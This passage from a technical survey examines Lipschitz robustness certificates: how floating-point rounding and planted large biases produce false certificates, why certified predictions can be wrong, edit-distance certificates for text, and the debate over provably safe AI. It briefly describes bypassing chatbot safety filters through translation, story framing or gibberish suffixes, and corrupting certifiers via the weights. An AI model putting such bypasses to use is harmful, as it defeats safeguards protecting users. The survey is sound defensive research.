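A program that adds 1 to x and then subtracts 1 returns x in exact arithmetic, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1 and the next larger number are 1.2 × 10^-7 apart. As x increases from 0, the output therefore stays at 0 until x passes about 6 × 10^-8, then jumps to 1.2 × 10^-7. The inputs on either side of the jump are 7 × 10^-15 apart, which gives a slope of about 17 million. Storing x more precisely would bring those inputs closer together without shrinking the jump, so no fixed Lipschitz constant is enough.

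Lipschitz certificates are usually conservative, but their slack does not always absorb rounding errors. Murray tested the three image classifiers that Tobler and colleagues had certified and found false certificates for all of them, at radii that depended on the number format. The search moved from a test image to just across a class boundary, then repeatedly halved the distance back until it had two very close inputs with different predictions.

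| Number format | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10^-4 to 9 × 10^-3 |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6 |
| 64-bit | 10^-16 to 5 × 10^-15 |

Murray then searched at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, using only images with ordinary pixel values and running the networks in 32-bit arithmetic, and found no false certificates. The rounding errors in these networks are tiny compared with the slack in most certificates, but the certifier never checks this.

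Someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this hardly changes the network's output, and the Lipschitz bound does not depend on biases. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the rounding errors become large compared with the neurons' original values. The altered classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, but Murray found that 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for a classifier of clothing images and 370 for the CIFAR-10 classifier. The search may have missed others.

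Murray corrects for rounding by subtracting an allowance from the margin before comparing the margin with the Lipschitz bound. The allowance covers errors at the image and at every other input within the radius. It reduced the share of certified digits from 95.7% to 95.5% and the share of certified CIFAR-10 images from 46.1% to 18.9%. Measuring the actual rounding errors with a 64-bit run raised the CIFAR-10 share to 33.0%. In 16-bit arithmetic the method certified nothing. Low precision is also a concern for larger certified networks. Brau and colleagues note that LipNeXt enforces its constraint in reduced precision, so its certificates depend on the arithmetic of the whole training process.

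### Rounding and a radius of 10^-129

The LipsFormer language model has a certified radius of around 10^-129, and accounting for rounding removes even that. Murray's rounding allowance grows from layer to layer by about the same factors as the Lipschitz bound. Murray's theory does not cover attention, but we can estimate what a similar method would give. A rounding error of 10^-7 in the first block, multiplied by the bounds of the remaining blocks, would require an allowance of more than 10^100, so a margin of 10 would fail the check even at a radius of zero. 64-bit arithmetic would reduce the allowance by only about nine orders of magnitude.

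A 64-bit floating-point format contains positive numbers as small as 5 × 10^-324, so two different inputs can lie within 10^-129 of each other, but only if every entry where they differ is within about 10^-113 of zero. The certificate therefore describes an idealised network with exact arithmetic and does not apply to any network that a computer runs.

### Stable predictions can be wrong

A certificate guarantees that a prediction will not change, whether or not the prediction is correct. Tobler and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier had certified predictions for 46.1% of test images at a radius of 0.141. Only 36.0% of test images were both certified and correctly classified, so about 22% of the certified predictions were wrong. Murray trained another network to recognise a type of particle collision, and about 24% of its certified predictions were wrong.

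Certified predictions were still more reliable than average. The CIFAR-10 classifier correctly classified 78% of the images it certified and 58% of all images.

We can count these errors only because the test images have labels. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) proved in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that a network's certified accuracy is also a lower limit on its accuracy in use, whatever an attacker does within the radius, if three conditions hold. The original inputs must come from the same distribution as the test data, inputs with different true labels must be at least two radii apart, and no perturbation within the radius may change the true label. Even then, the limit applies to average accuracy, so we still cannot tell which certified predictions are right.

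### Small in the norm and small to a person

Some changes that people barely notice are large in the Euclidean norm. Suppose the left half of a 32 by 32 pixel color image is black and the right half is white. Moving the edge between them by one pixel changes 96 values from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 9.8, about 70 times the usual radius of 0.141. Attackers also have no reason to keep their changes small. Mangal and colleagues cite researchers who fooled face recognition with printed eyeglasses and made driving systems misread stop signs with stickers.

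Mangal and colleagues defend norm-based certificates as a minimal requirement. A network that changes its answer because of an invisible perturbation is unlikely to withstand a visible one. They also cite evidence that training against small perturbations can help against other kinds of change. Certificates can cover some of those changes, such as rotations, by bounding the angle instead of the change in pixel values. But Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can write down a formula for when two images mean the same thing. A second network could estimate the similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

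### Distances between texts

Text has no invisible perturbations of this kind, because a language model looks up a fixed vector for each token and no text produces the vectors in between. A certificate stated as a distance between token vectors covers a different text only if its radius reaches another token's vector.

For Newhouse and colleagues' language model with a bound of 10, the certified radius was about 0.003 at a margin of 10. Two unrelated token vectors of size 1 are nearly perpendicular, so they are about 1.4 apart, more than 400 times the radius. Related words may have closer vectors, but even a tenth of that distance is far outside the radius. Certifying the replacement of one token with an unrelated one at the same margin would require a bound of about 0.02. Inserting a word changes the input even more, because it moves every later token to a new position.

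Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, 2025) measure perturbations in edits instead. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. It satisfies the axioms of a distance (*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, 2026), so a Lipschitz bound can limit how much the scores change per edit. Their method, LipsLev, works for convolutional networks that read one character at a time.

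1. Each character has a vector. One edit changes the sequence of vectors by at most the length of the longest vector or the greatest distance between two vectors, whichever is larger.
2. A convolutional layer applies a different matrix to each position in a sliding window. Each character passes through all those positions, so the layer's bound is the sum of the matrices' norms.
3. The network adds up the results over the whole text and computes a score for each class. A last factor bounds how much the difference between two scores can change.
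4. The product of these factors, G, is the most that the lead over a rival class can change per edit. The certified radius is the lead divided by G, rounded down to a whole number of edits.

For example, with a lead of 2.7 and G = 1, the prediction is safe against any two edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained networks with G at most 1 on four datasets. For one edit, they could also check exactly whether a prediction was safe by trying every possible change, up to 85,686 for a single text. The results below are for networks that use the ℓ1 norm internally.

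| Task | Clean accuracy | Certified, one edit | Exact, one edit | Certified, two edits | Under attack, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 69.6% | 34.5% | 54.4% | 12.5% | 37.8% |
| Opinions in single sentences | 69.7% | 18.7% | 45.2% | 1.8% | 26.1% |
| Opinions in film reviews | 69.6% | 28.7% | 61.0% | 6.8% | 52.2% |
| Fake news | 98.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 75.3% | 79.3% |

The exact figures let us tell a loose proof from a weak attack, which we can't do for large image classifiers. For one edit, accuracy under attack was within 0.2 percentage points of the exact result on every task, so nearly all of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack comes from the looseness of the proof. The proof is almost tight on the fake news task, although that test used only 50 texts.

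Obtaining these certificates reduces accuracy substantially. On the single-sentence task, ordinarily trained networks reached 86% to 89% accuracy but had no certified predictions, while the constrained networks reached only 63% to 67%. Always choosing the more common answer would score about 56%. The networks also have only one convolutional layer. Extending the method to transformers would require a bound for the tokenizer, the program that groups characters into tokens, because one edit can change how it divides the surrounding text. It would also require a finite bound, in terms of edits, for standard attention.

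### Rephrased requests

Neither the distance between token vectors nor the number of edits measures how much two texts differ in meaning. "The film is now showing" and "The film is not showing" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings. Two requests for the same information may share hardly any words.

This limits how much either kind of certificate could improve a chatbot's safety. Suppose a filter correctly blocks a harmful request, and we can prove that changing up to ten characters won't alter its decision. A user can still translate the request, present it as part of a story or rewrite it from scratch. Each of these changes most of the characters and most of the token vectors, so the new request lies far outside the certified region. Mangal and colleagues describe another attack, in which adding a string of apparent gibberish to a request can make a chatbot answer a question it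 would otherwise refuse. Each added character counts as one edit, so the proof doesn't cover a string longer than ten characters.

Certifying the filter against all rephrasings would require a formal definition of when two requests mean the same thing. A Lipschitz bound cannot provide that definition, however tight it is.

### The dispute over formal guarantees

Some researchers hope that proofs can make advanced AI safe. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only dependable way to control systems more intelligent than people, because no system can do what is provably impossible. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose a scheme with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification. They argue that testing is inadequate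 because an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, which is much the same worry that led to research on Lipschitz certificates.

A Lipschitz certificate is a small example of this scheme. Its model of the world is that an attacker can add any perturbation shorter than the radius, and its specification is that the predicted class must stay the same. Each can be written in one line of mathematics, so the only difficult part is finding a good bound for the network.

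Critics reply that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, for which we lack accurate enough models and precise enough specifications. They doubt, for example, that anyone could soon prove whether a DNA sequence is dangerous or whether a chatbot's answer will help spread disinformation. They also point out that engineers formally checked the design of the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but had no proof that the landing would succeed.

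This objection is convincing for input-perturbation bounds. Even if we knew a language model's exact Lipschitz constant, we would still have to decide which requests are equivalent and which answers are harmful. The advocates are still right that no future attack can overturn a sound certificate within its stated norm and radius. Such a certificate may also contribute to a larger safety case. Mangal and colleagues cite work on vehicles and other camera-guided machines, in which a more accurate vision network allowed stronger proofs about the whole system. Networks trained for robustness also tended to be more accurate on inputs where their predictions were stable.

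### Uses for a loose bound

Limiting weight norms can be useful even if the resulting Lipschitz bound certifies nothing. Newhouse and colleagues trained the network whose bound was 10^264 without layer normalisation, the usual rescaling of queries and keys, or a limit on the output scores. Developers use these techniques to stop a large model's internal values from growing until training fails. Caps on the individual weight matrices kept this network's training stable, and the value of the overall bound had no effect. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that similar caps could prevent sudden failures in models with a trillion parameters, but their largest network had 145 million.

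They also suggest that small activations could make it easier to use number formats with fewer bits, which save memory and computation. Half precision, a common 16-bit format, cannot represent numbers above 65,504. The largest activation in the original speedrun network exceeds that limit, while the largest activations in the capped networks are far below it.

An approximate bound can also guide training. Tobler and colleagues consider GloRo's code good enough for training robust networks, provided a verified certifier checks the predictions once the network is in use.

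Other applications need a bound that is close to the true constant. Brau and colleagues describe simulations of audio circuits in which a network runs repeatedly on its own results. The simulation is certain to settle if the network's Lipschitz constant is below 1, because each pass then shrinks differences. Neither a bound of 1.1 nor one of 10^130 can prove that the constant is below 1. In differential privacy, developers add noise during training to hide the influence of any one person's data. The noise has to be proportional to a bound on that influence, so a bound ten times too high requires ten times as much noise as necessary.
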